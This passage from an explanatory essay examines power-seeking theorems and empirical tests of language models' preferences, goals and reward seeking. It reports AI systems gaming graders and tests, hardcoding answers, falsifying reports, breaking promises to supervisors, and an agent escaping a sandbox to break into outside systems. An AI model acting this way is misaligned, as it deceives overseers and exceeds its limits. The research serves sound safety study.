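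Thorstad also shows how much the theorem depends on how we count states. His example replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it does things like counting sheep. If Dreamland has ten outcomes, it contains ten of the fifteen in the example, and two thirds of agents with random goals will choose to go there. If we believe this prediction, adding Dreamland is an easy fix for the danger. But a sensible agent might regard counting sheep as much the same as being switched off, in which case counting states is a poor guide to its behaviour.

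Another problem with the swapping argument is that neither a person's upbringing nor an AI system's training assigns values at random. Suppose Thorstad could help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her. Most ways of rearranging the values he gives to these outcomes would favour a crime, but this doesn't make him lucky to be law-abiding. Turner and colleagues later added to *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* the related caveat that optimal policies can be qualitatively different from those that real systems learn.

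This is a strong objection to using the theorem on its own to predict what AI systems will do. How much it reassures us depends on how well training works. An upbringing is good evidence about a person's values because we have watched billions of people grow up. Anyone who accepts the premise about unchosen goals will think training is much weaker evidence about a machine's values. The theorem does not support that premise, but it gives a reason to worry if the premise is true.

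### What random desires make more likely

Gallow grants for the sake of argument that a superintelligent agent, Sia, has random desires, and asks what she would then do. Sia maximises expected utility. Before we learn anything about her desires, we expect every possible world to satisfy them equally well, and learning how much she likes one world would not change what we expect of the others.

In any single decision between two acts, however elaborate, Sia is equally likely to prefer either one. Three biases appear when there are three or more acts or a series of choices.

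**Sia is more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance.** Suppose we express our uncertainty about how much Sia likes each world as a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The expected utility of an act that leads to one world for certain has the same standard deviation. If an act could lead to any of four worlds with equal probability, its expected utility is the average over those worlds, which cuts the standard deviation to 0.5. The certain act is therefore more likely to have the highest expected utility, and also more likely to have the lowest. The effect can be modest. In Gallow's illustration with three acts, the chances of being chosen are 38%, 33% and 29%.

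Sia will often keep her desires. Suppose she can either keep her present desires and then choose between *a* and *b*, or adopt new desires that will make her choose *a*. If she keeps her present desires, she can choose the better of two outcomes. Changing them leads to a third outcome. If we know nothing that distinguishes the three, there is a two-in-three chance that she can reach the best one by keeping her desires.

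Sia favours choices that lead to more choices. If she can take one of five prizes today or wait for the other four, there is a four-in-five chance that the prize she wants most is among those four.

The last bias is consistent with Turner and colleagues' theorem, but Gallow denies that it is a bias towards survival. Suppose Sia can either stop, which keeps her safe and ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If she survives, she faces the same choice again. More of her possible plans begin with playing than with stopping, so, other things being equal, she is more likely to play. Gallow also finds no general bias towards acquiring resources or improving her own intelligence. Someone who wants a quart of milk delivered as soon as possible does not want the delivery agent to stop to gather resources on the way.

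The biases also don't point clearly towards eliminating humanity. People could threaten Sia's plans, but a world without them might give her fewer choices, since agents keep forcing decisions on each other. The success of an attempt to wipe them out would also depend on how they responded, which would leave a lot to chance. Even if the biases made eliminating humanity more likely than each alternative, it could still be very unlikely. For example, someone asked to name a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but will probably say neither.

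### Power as a wider choice of lotteries

Tarsney is more sympathetic to the idea that most goals favour power. Tarsney defines an agent's power by the set of lotteries it can bring about, and proves that an agent with a random utility function will more likely than not choose one position over another if it allows everything the other does and more. If the more powerful position improves on the other in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it, unless it values all outcomes equally.

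Money is a rough example of power that helps in every direction. Suppose there are three possible outcomes. A poor agent can give any one of them a 50% chance, with 25% for each of the others, while a rich agent can give any one a 60% chance, with 20% for each of the others. If an agent's utilities are 1, 0.5 and 0, the best it can do is:

- Poor: 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.625
- Rich: 0.6 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.7

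The rich position is better whichever outcome the agent likes best. The agent would even accept a risk of almost 11% of getting its worst outcome in return for becoming rich, because 0.89 × 0.7 is still about 0.62.

Survival works in a similar way. A dead agent can influence nothing, so a living one could in principle get the same result by doing nothing. Tarsney and Gallow reach different conclusions about survival because they make different assumptions about what an agent can care about. Tarsney's argument treats being dead and being alive but idle as the same outcome if the rest of the world turns out the same. Gallow lets Sia care about her own choices, so these are different outcomes for her, and she might prefer to be dead. As with Shah's twitching robot, an agent that can care about anything in its whole history is much harder to predict than one that cares only about results.

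Most real choices open up some possibilities and close off others. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will prefer. Suppose there are four outcomes. One position lets the agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. Another lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 50%, leaving the other three at one sixth each.

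| | Rule out one outcome | Favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easily pleased agent: one outcome worth 0, the rest worth 1 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard-to-please agent: one outcome worth 1, the rest worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The easily pleased agent wants protection from the one outcome it considers bad, while the hard-to-please agent wants a better chance of the one outcome it considers good. An agent's kind of goal therefore affects which position gives it more useful power.

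The prediction that expected utility maximisers will seek power is strongest for absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome for certain. No expected utility maximiser can do better than having such power, and near-absolute power is nearly as good. A system with a real chance of gaining it would therefore have reason to try, unless its prospects were already very good or it would have to risk or give up too much in the attempt. Where many powerful agents keep each other in check, as people and governments do now, seeking power is risky and uses up other opportunities, so the prediction is much weaker.

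Gaining power doesn't always mean taking it from someone else. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza. They all want mushrooms and green peppers, but if any one of them asked for something different, the others would give way, so each has absolute power over the toppings. Agents compete for power when they want different things and won't give way, so it matters a lot whether an AI system's goals conflict with ours.

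### Agents that do not maximise expected utility

Gallow and Tarsney both assume that the agent maximises expected utility, but agents that choose in other ways also tend to keep their options open. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli extended the earlier theorem in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) to any way of choosing that depends only on the expected utilities of the outcomes. In the example with two rooms, an agent that picks at random among the outcomes it finds good enough will go right half the time, because each of the six outcomes is equally likely to be its final choice. An agent that always picks the outcome it likes least will also go right half the time. The result therefore holds despite the failures of rationality that Bales expects from real systems, and it has little to do with how well an agent pursues a goal.

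Other predictions depend more on the standard theory. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author, argues that being rational about means does not require an agent to preserve its goals. Sia is biased towards keeping her desires because she uses her present desires to judge worlds in which she would have different ones. An agent that does this has a reason to protect its goals, but other agents might not do it.

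Incomplete preferences can remove some of the pressure to seek power. In Thornley's design for an agent that does not resist shutdown, the agent has preferences only between histories of the same length. It could still want money or computing power, because these help it do better within a history of any given length.

An agent could also be averse to seeking power as such. Tarsney accepts that no goal is certain to attract an agent that might have such an aversion. If we knew nothing about the agent, we would have to consider a basic attraction to power just as likely, and the usefulness of power would still make the agent more likely to seek it than avoid it. But developers are not in that position, because they can try to train an aversion to power into their systems and then test whether it holds when power would help with the task.

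## How trained AI models compare with the ideal

Researchers have begun to test the risk argument's predictions about advanced AI on trained language models. Their studies measure three different things: whether a model states consistent preferences, whether it persists on a task until the task is finished, and whether it has a stable final goal that nobody assigned and that it pursues across many situations. A model could have the first two properties without the third. The risk argument depends on the third, which is the hardest to measure.

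### Utility functions fitted to forced choices

In 2025, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues made language models choose between pairs of outcomes, drawn from a list of 510, and fitted a utility function to each model's choices. Their method treats the utility of an outcome as a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The probability that the model chooses A over B is then

P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)),

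where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. Suppose A, B and C have means of 2, 1 and 0, each with a variance of 0.5. The model should choose A over B 84% of the time, B over C 84% of the time, and A over C 98% of the time. A model with circular preferences would fit badly, because no three means can each be higher than the next.

Mazeika and colleagues reported that the models' preferences were stable and transitive, and that they were more coherent in larger, more capable models. Developers had not intended some of these preferences, such as valuing people of some nationalities above others.

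Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the procedure with seven newer models and four kinds of outcome. They fitted utilities to some of each model's choices and used those utilities to predict the rest. The predictions were right 94.4% of the time on average, and at least 88.9% for every model and kind of outcome.

These results show that a model's answers to one type of question are consistent enough for a short list of numbers to summarise them, much as a representation theorem summarises orderly preferences. They don't show that the model uses those numbers for anything else.

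### Strengthening one side of the choice

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested whether this consistency holds when the options change. Someone who prefers A to B should also prefer an improved A to B. A model has circular preferences if it prefers A to B, improved A to A, and B to improved A.

Claude Opus 4.6 was given statements from Mazeika and colleagues' list and wrote three weaker and three stronger versions of each, making a "ladder" of seven steps. A ladder about an endangered species, for example, might run from slightly slowing its decline to restoring it everywhere it once lived. People reviewed the ladders, and another model checked that the steps were in the right order. These checks left 100 of the 146 ladders.

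Each model then compared every step with 30 fixed statements from outside the ladder, 20 times per pair. For each ladder and outside statement, this produced a curve of seven win rates. Ajayi and colleagues counted a curve as consistent if the win rate never fell as the ladder statement got stronger. With 3,000 curves per model, the shares of consistent curves included:

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
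|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |

The 16 configurations averaged 59.5%. Reasoning before answering helped every GPT-5.4 model but made GLM-4.5 less consistent. Mini beat the full GPT-5.4 with and without reasoning, and Llama 3.1 8B, a small and much older model, scored 60.0%. These results count against a simple link between scale and coherence, though three sizes of one model are a small sample. Developers often train small models to imitate larger ones, which makes the effect of size hard to isolate.

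When the models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they picked the stronger one 97.3% of the time. A model could therefore rank step 5 above step 4 and still choose step 4 more often when each was compared with the same outside statement.

However, the test fails a whole curve for even a small dip, such as step 4 winning 10 of its 20 comparisons and step 5 winning 9. Many failures must be small dips like this, because curves with no reversals fitted the win rates closely, with an average R² of 0.93. The test also passes flat curves, so a model that rejects the ladder statement at all seven steps passes because its win rate never falls. Opus 4.6 had the highest share of consistent curves, but its curves were unusually flat, and it was the least likely of the models to show a statistically significant trend across the steps. Part of its lead may come from responding less to the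 changes.

Consistency also varied by subject. With reasoning on, the models averaged 89% on ladders about life and species, 43% on religion and 39% on personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models reproduce the disagreements in their training text. The models usually chose the same side in nearly all 20 trials, so random picking probably doesn't explain most of the failures. It could explain some of them, because a model with preferential gaps may pick arbitrarily when it has to choose between options it cannot rank.

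### Choices between gambles

Expected utility theory is mainly about lotteries, but the outcomes in Ajayi and colleagues' study were all certain. In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models a choice between a sure number of tokens and an even chance of 20 tokens or none. They varied the sure amount from 5 to 15 to find each model's certainty equivalent, the amount at which it switches from the gamble to the sure amount. The gamble is worth 10 tokens on average. Because the sure amounts were whole numbers, a model that gambles when offered 9 but accepts 10 has a certainty equivalent of about 9.5, which counts as risk neutral.

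OpenAI's full-size models moved towards this figure over time. GPT-4.1 switched at 7.57 tokens, GPT-5.1 at 9.29 and GPT-5.6 at 9.49. Mikaelson and colleagues also reworded the question in 37 ways and added 31 different sentences that should not have mattered. GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6 barely changed their answers. Claude Opus 5 was much less stable. Its certainty equivalent shifted by about 1.5 tokens depending on whether it saw all the sure amounts together or one at a time. (Mikaelson and colleagues' text calls Opus 5 the most stable of the four, but their figures measure spread, so its higher figures mean the opposite.)

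Their explanation is that newer models calculate the expected value. The older models came closer to risk neutrality when they could see all the options at once or write out their reasoning, both of which make the calculation easier. So in these simple games, some models appear to actually calculate expected value, whereas decision theorists usually claim only that an agent chooses as if it did.

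This does not extend to every gamble. When the prizes were dollars, the four leading models tested became more cautious as the stakes rose. For an even chance of $5 million or $15 million, the sure amounts they would accept were roughly:

| Model | Sure amount |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9.2 million |
| Claude Opus 5 | $8.5 million |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | $8.5 million |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | $7.6 million |

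This kind of caution doesn't violate any axiom of expected utility theory, as Bernoulli's example of the pauper shows. Opus 5's response to the layout of the question is harder to reconcile with the theory, because the layout changed neither the prizes nor the probabilities.

Several models also took different risks depending on whom they were choosing for. Kimi K3's certainty equivalent was 9.60 tokens when it chose for itself and 7.76 when it chose for a human, while GPT-5.6 Sol showed no such difference. Newer models are not all converging on risk neutrality, since Claude Opus 5.5, a model from September 2026, was more risk-averse than Opus 5 and often refused to choose.

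Like the forced choices, these gambles test whether a model's answers are consistent. All of them had even odds, so they provide little evidence of how a model would treat a tiny chance of disaster. Mikaelson and colleagues add that a model's answers about lotteries may not predict how it acts as an agent.

### Whether stated preferences motivate anything

Zhou and Ackerman tested whether a model works harder for outcomes it claims to prefer. They asked seven models to write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese. The prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund an outcome if the model's entry won. That outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking in one version of the prompt and from the bottom third in the other. Three AI judges compared the work produced under the two versions without seeing the promised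 outcomes.

The main comparison used 8,400 pairs of prompts. Zhou and Ackerman also changed the prompt in other ways to check that the models could write better or worse and that the judges would notice.

| Version of the prompt | Compared with | Share of wins, without ties |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranks high | Outcome it ranks low | 51.2% |
| Added instruction to make a strong effort | No such instruction | 76.8% |
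| "World-class" writer | "Skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance, with a 95% confidence interval of 48.7% to 53.6%. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable effect. Instructions to make an effort worked in 25 of the 28.

An ideal agent might also score 50% on the first comparison. Many of the low-ranked outcomes still involved saving lives, so an agent that lost nothing by trying would do its best for either outcome. But an instruction to try harder would not improve such an agent's writing, and it improved the models' writing considerably, even though both versions of that prompt promised funding for a children's hospital. The models could therefore have written better than they did, and offering them a preferred outcome did not make them do so.

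The models may not have believed the sponsor was real, and the experiment measured only the quality of short pieces of writing. Zhou and Ackerman cite earlier work in which a model's preferences did predict its advice on donations and its refusals. The models also wrote worse when the prompt mentioned harmful outcomes, so stated consequences can affect their work, although training against harmful requests may explain this. Still, a utility function that predicts 94% of a model's choices but has no measurable effect on its work is poor evidence of a goal.

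### Persistence on an assigned task

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* tests whether a model pursues a goal it has been given. The researchers gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, a text map of a small maze and asked it to reach a goal square one move at a time. On 7-by-7 grids, 97.3% of its moves were the best available, falling to 78.7% on 15-by-15 grids. Rotating the maze, reflecting it, or swapping the start and the goal made no significant difference, so the model was responding to the task rather than the particular layout.

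However, the model sometimes went for keys it didn't need. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door, the model still picked up the now useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves took it closer to the key. Another maze had two equally short routes, with a useless key on one of them. The model picked up that key 67.3% of the time. It reached the goal in 71.4% of those runs, compared with 75.5% in the same maze without a key.

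The chest-opening agent described earlier came to value keys because its training rewarded it for using them. GPT-OSS-20B more likely learned from text that keys usually mean progress in games. Keys usually accompany success, and they influenced both agents even when they were no longer useful.

An agent that makes a wrong move may still be pursuing its goal but have misread the maze. The researchers therefore trained a second, smaller network to reconstruct the model's map of the maze from its internal activity. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right on the reconstructed map. Some would have matched by chance, since there are only four possible moves. The reconstruction also identified only about 70% to 75% of the squares correctly, and changing the model's internal activity altered its moves only when the researchers changed every layer at once. The evidence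 that the model was following this map is therefore suggestive at best.

This study measures persistence. The goal came from the prompt and lasted for one maze, so the results aren't evidence for or against the model having any goal of its own.

### Consistent and inconsistent errors

If a capable system pursued a bad goal, we might expect its failures to follow a pattern. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask whether they do. They run the same model on the same question many times and divide its error into two parts:

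error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance is how much its answers vary around their own average. "Error incoherence" is the share of the error that comes from variance. It ranges from 0, when the model makes the same mistake every time, to 1, when its mistakes cancel out on average. Suppose the right answer is 10:

| Model's answers | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error incoherence |
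|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 14 | 16 | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| 10 or 14, equally often | 4 | 4 | 8 | 0.5 |
| 6 or 14, equally often | 0 | 16 | 16 | 1 |
| 10 nine times in ten, otherwise 14 | 0.16 | 1.44 | 1.6 | 0.9 |

For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues used a version of this formula based on the probability of each answer. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025, on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety.

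Their firmest finding is that errors became less consistent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This could be because harder questions take longer, so they also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer half had less consistent errors, though both halves were about equally accurate.

The effect of model size was mixed. On easy questions, the errors of the larger Qwen3 models were more consistent than those of the smaller ones. On the hardest questions, the larger models' errors tended to be less consistent, but this trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. As the networks got larger, bias fell faster than variance, meaning that they learned the correct target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

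Averaging several answers reduces the variance. Averaging 16 answers from the third model in the table would cut the variance from 16 to 1. An agent acting in the world often can't average its attempts, because it can't take back an action and try again.

Hägele and colleagues concluded that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their example is an AI system that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry.

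Critics objected that error incoherence does not measure goals. A very capable system with a variance of 0.001 and a squared bias of 0.000001 would have an error incoherence of 0.999, but this would not show whether it had goals. The model in the last row of the table has only one way of going wrong, yet it scores 0.9 because it goes wrong only occasionally. An agent that pursued the same harmful aim in one run out of ten would get the same score. Randomness can also be part of a good strategy, as in poker.

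Another objection is that longer attempts may produce more varied mistakes because of the questions, whichever model is answering. Some questions may have several wrong answers that look plausible only after a long argument.

In response, Hägele and colleagues revised their summary to refer to incoherence in errors and to describe its relationship with intelligence as inconsistent. One of them defended the broader conclusion by arguing that a system secretly pursuing its own goal would consistently produce the same unwanted result, which would be measured as bias. He also expected measured trends to predict the behaviour of advanced systems better than thought experiments do.

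The reply works for a system that acts on its goal during the test. If a system behaved well whenever it suspected it was being tested, it would show no such bias, and its remaining mistakes would be ordinary ones. The study therefore measures how consistent a model's wrong answers are, and offers at most indirect evidence about final goals. Its tasks also had clear and correct targets. Hägele and colleagues accept that an AI system could coherently pursue a bad goal if its training rewarded that goal.

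### Siding with the grader

Reinforcement learning could accidentally reward a model for having the goal of getting high scores. During training, an automated grader scores the model's output. As long as the grader rewards what users want, a model that tries to get high scores, which researchers call a reward seeker, behaves just like one that tries to help its users.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, test whether a model follows what its grader rewards or what its developer wants by changing what the model believes about each. They train two copies of the model on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards single quotation marks in computer code, while OpenAI's leadership wants double ones. The other copy's documents reverse these preferences. The documents describe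 only the preferences, so they give the model no example of an AI system obeying the grader to imitate. If both copies use the style that they believe the grader rewards, the model is following the grader's preference over the leadership's.

The size of the effect is

gap = ln(R₁/(1 − R₁)) − ln(R₂/(1 − R₂)),

where R₁ is how often a model does something when it believes the grader rewards it and its rival opposes it, and R₂ is how often it does so when the roles are reversed. This scale allows for the fact that a rate already close to 0% or 100% has little room to move.

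To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b to please either the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified whom each version had been trained to please. The main exception was the version trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four tests. The original model already favoured the grader, so the training may not have been strong enough to overcome that.

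They then applied the method to four stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, the model increasingly sided with the grader against users, leadership and a fictional EU law. Its choices among the other three changed much less. The shift toward the grader was clear in some tests and uncertain in others.

The most striking result involves honesty. A model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it cannot finish its coding task without breaking that promise. These are the rates at which it broke it:

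| Stage of training | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

In each case, the model believed that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite. The late version's honesty therefore depended heavily on what it thought the grader would reward. Højmark and colleagues found a similar pattern in a test where the model could falsify reports.

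They also examined models that other researchers had trained to cheat on coding tests. When the grader's preference changed, coding style shifted by an average of 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 in the version trained to cheat. For Kimi K2.5, the shift was 2 points before this training and 15 after. Training a model to cheat in one way seems to make it more responsive to graders in general, though the size of the effect differed greatly between the two models.

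At the early stage, both sets of documents made the model break its promise far less often than before it had read them, probably because they drew attention to honesty. This makes the individual rates hard to interpret, but it doesn't easily explain why the gap between them grew. A more important limitation is that the model had no safety training, unlike the versions that people use.

Of the studies so far, this one comes closest to measuring a general aim, because the same tendency appears in tasks as different as formatting code and keeping a promise. But it does not establish that a model has a stable final goal. A model might seek reward for its own sake or to protect some other goal from further training, and the method cannot distinguish the two. A model may also seek reward when coding but not in ordinary conversation.

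Evidence from newer models supports the same conclusion. Højmark and colleagues cite an evaluation by METR, a group that tests AI systems, in which GPT-5.6 Sol slipped code into its early submissions to reveal hidden tests. METR detected more cheating from it than from any other public model it had evaluated with the same software. In Claude Fable 5, researchers at Anthropic found internal signals that differed between tasks that were easier and harder to cheat on. Altering the model's internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training. This shows that the representation helped to cause the behaviour, which is stronger evidence than a correlation.

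*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a course project published in December 2026, applied Højmark and colleagues' method to Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find reward seeking. One small project does not overturn the o3 results, but it suggests that reinforcement learning does not always produce reward seekers.

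### Why varied training may favour reward seeking

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, gives a mathematical account of why some traits spread during reinforcement learning. The account predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward.

A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose a model starts out 100 times more likely to use a trick that suits one environment than to work out what the grader wants. Each round of training multiplies by 1.1 the weight of every strategy that works in that round's environment.

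- **One environment, 100 rounds:** Both strategies work every time, so both weights grow by a factor of 1.1¹⁰⁰ ≈ 13,800. The trick is still 100 times more likely.
- **Ten environments, 10 rounds each:** Each environment has its own trick, whose weight grows by a factor of only 1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6. Reward seeking works in all ten, so its weight still grows by a factor of 13,800. It ends up about 53 times more likely than any one trick.

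*Physics of RL* presents an earlier toy model and similarly concludes that enough variety in training can make reward seeking dominant, even if it starts out very rare.

Developers now train models on many tasks, so reward seeking should become more common if this prediction holds. That result would answer part of Shah's objection that nothing about intelligence requires a system to care about anything. A system could acquire a general aim because that aim keeps earning reward, whether or not its preferences satisfy any axioms.

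But the calculation would favour any strategy that works everywhere, including doing what the developers intended. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train beneficial traits in realistic scenarios. The model improved on dozens of tests of aligned behaviour, including some in areas the training had not covered, and the gains persisted when testers tried to undermine them. Much may depend on how often the grader makes mistakes, because a reward seeker outscores a model that does what its developers want only where the grader rewards cheating. Where it rewards only good work, the two score the same and training favours neither.

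### Agents that go past their limits

Some of this behaviour has appeared outside experiments. In 2026 OpenAI disclosed a series of incidents in which its agents kept pursuing a task beyond the limits set for them. *Whoever Defines the Reward Defines the Intelligence* (Brinsa, 2026) describes one from July. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills in an environment that was supposed to be isolated, and had relaxed some of the models' usual restrictions for the test. An agent escaped by exploiting a previously unknown vulnerability and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

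Incidents like this are evidence of persistence. The agent found its own way to reach its goal and ignored a boundary that its developers cared about, as we would expect from the instrumental convergence thesis when a system has a strong goal and little concern for anything else. But the goal came from a hacking test, which rewards breaking into computers. Nothing in Brinsa's account suggests that the agent wanted access to other systems for a purpose of its own.

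Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes more everyday misbehaviour, in which models write the expected answers to a test directly into their code or play down problems with their work. According to the paper, this misbehaviour is still somewhat incoherent but increasingly resembles that of a system that aims to score well. To confirm that a model has this aim, researchers would have to find it giving up other things for a high score in many unrelated tasks, including some where nobody had asked it to do well.
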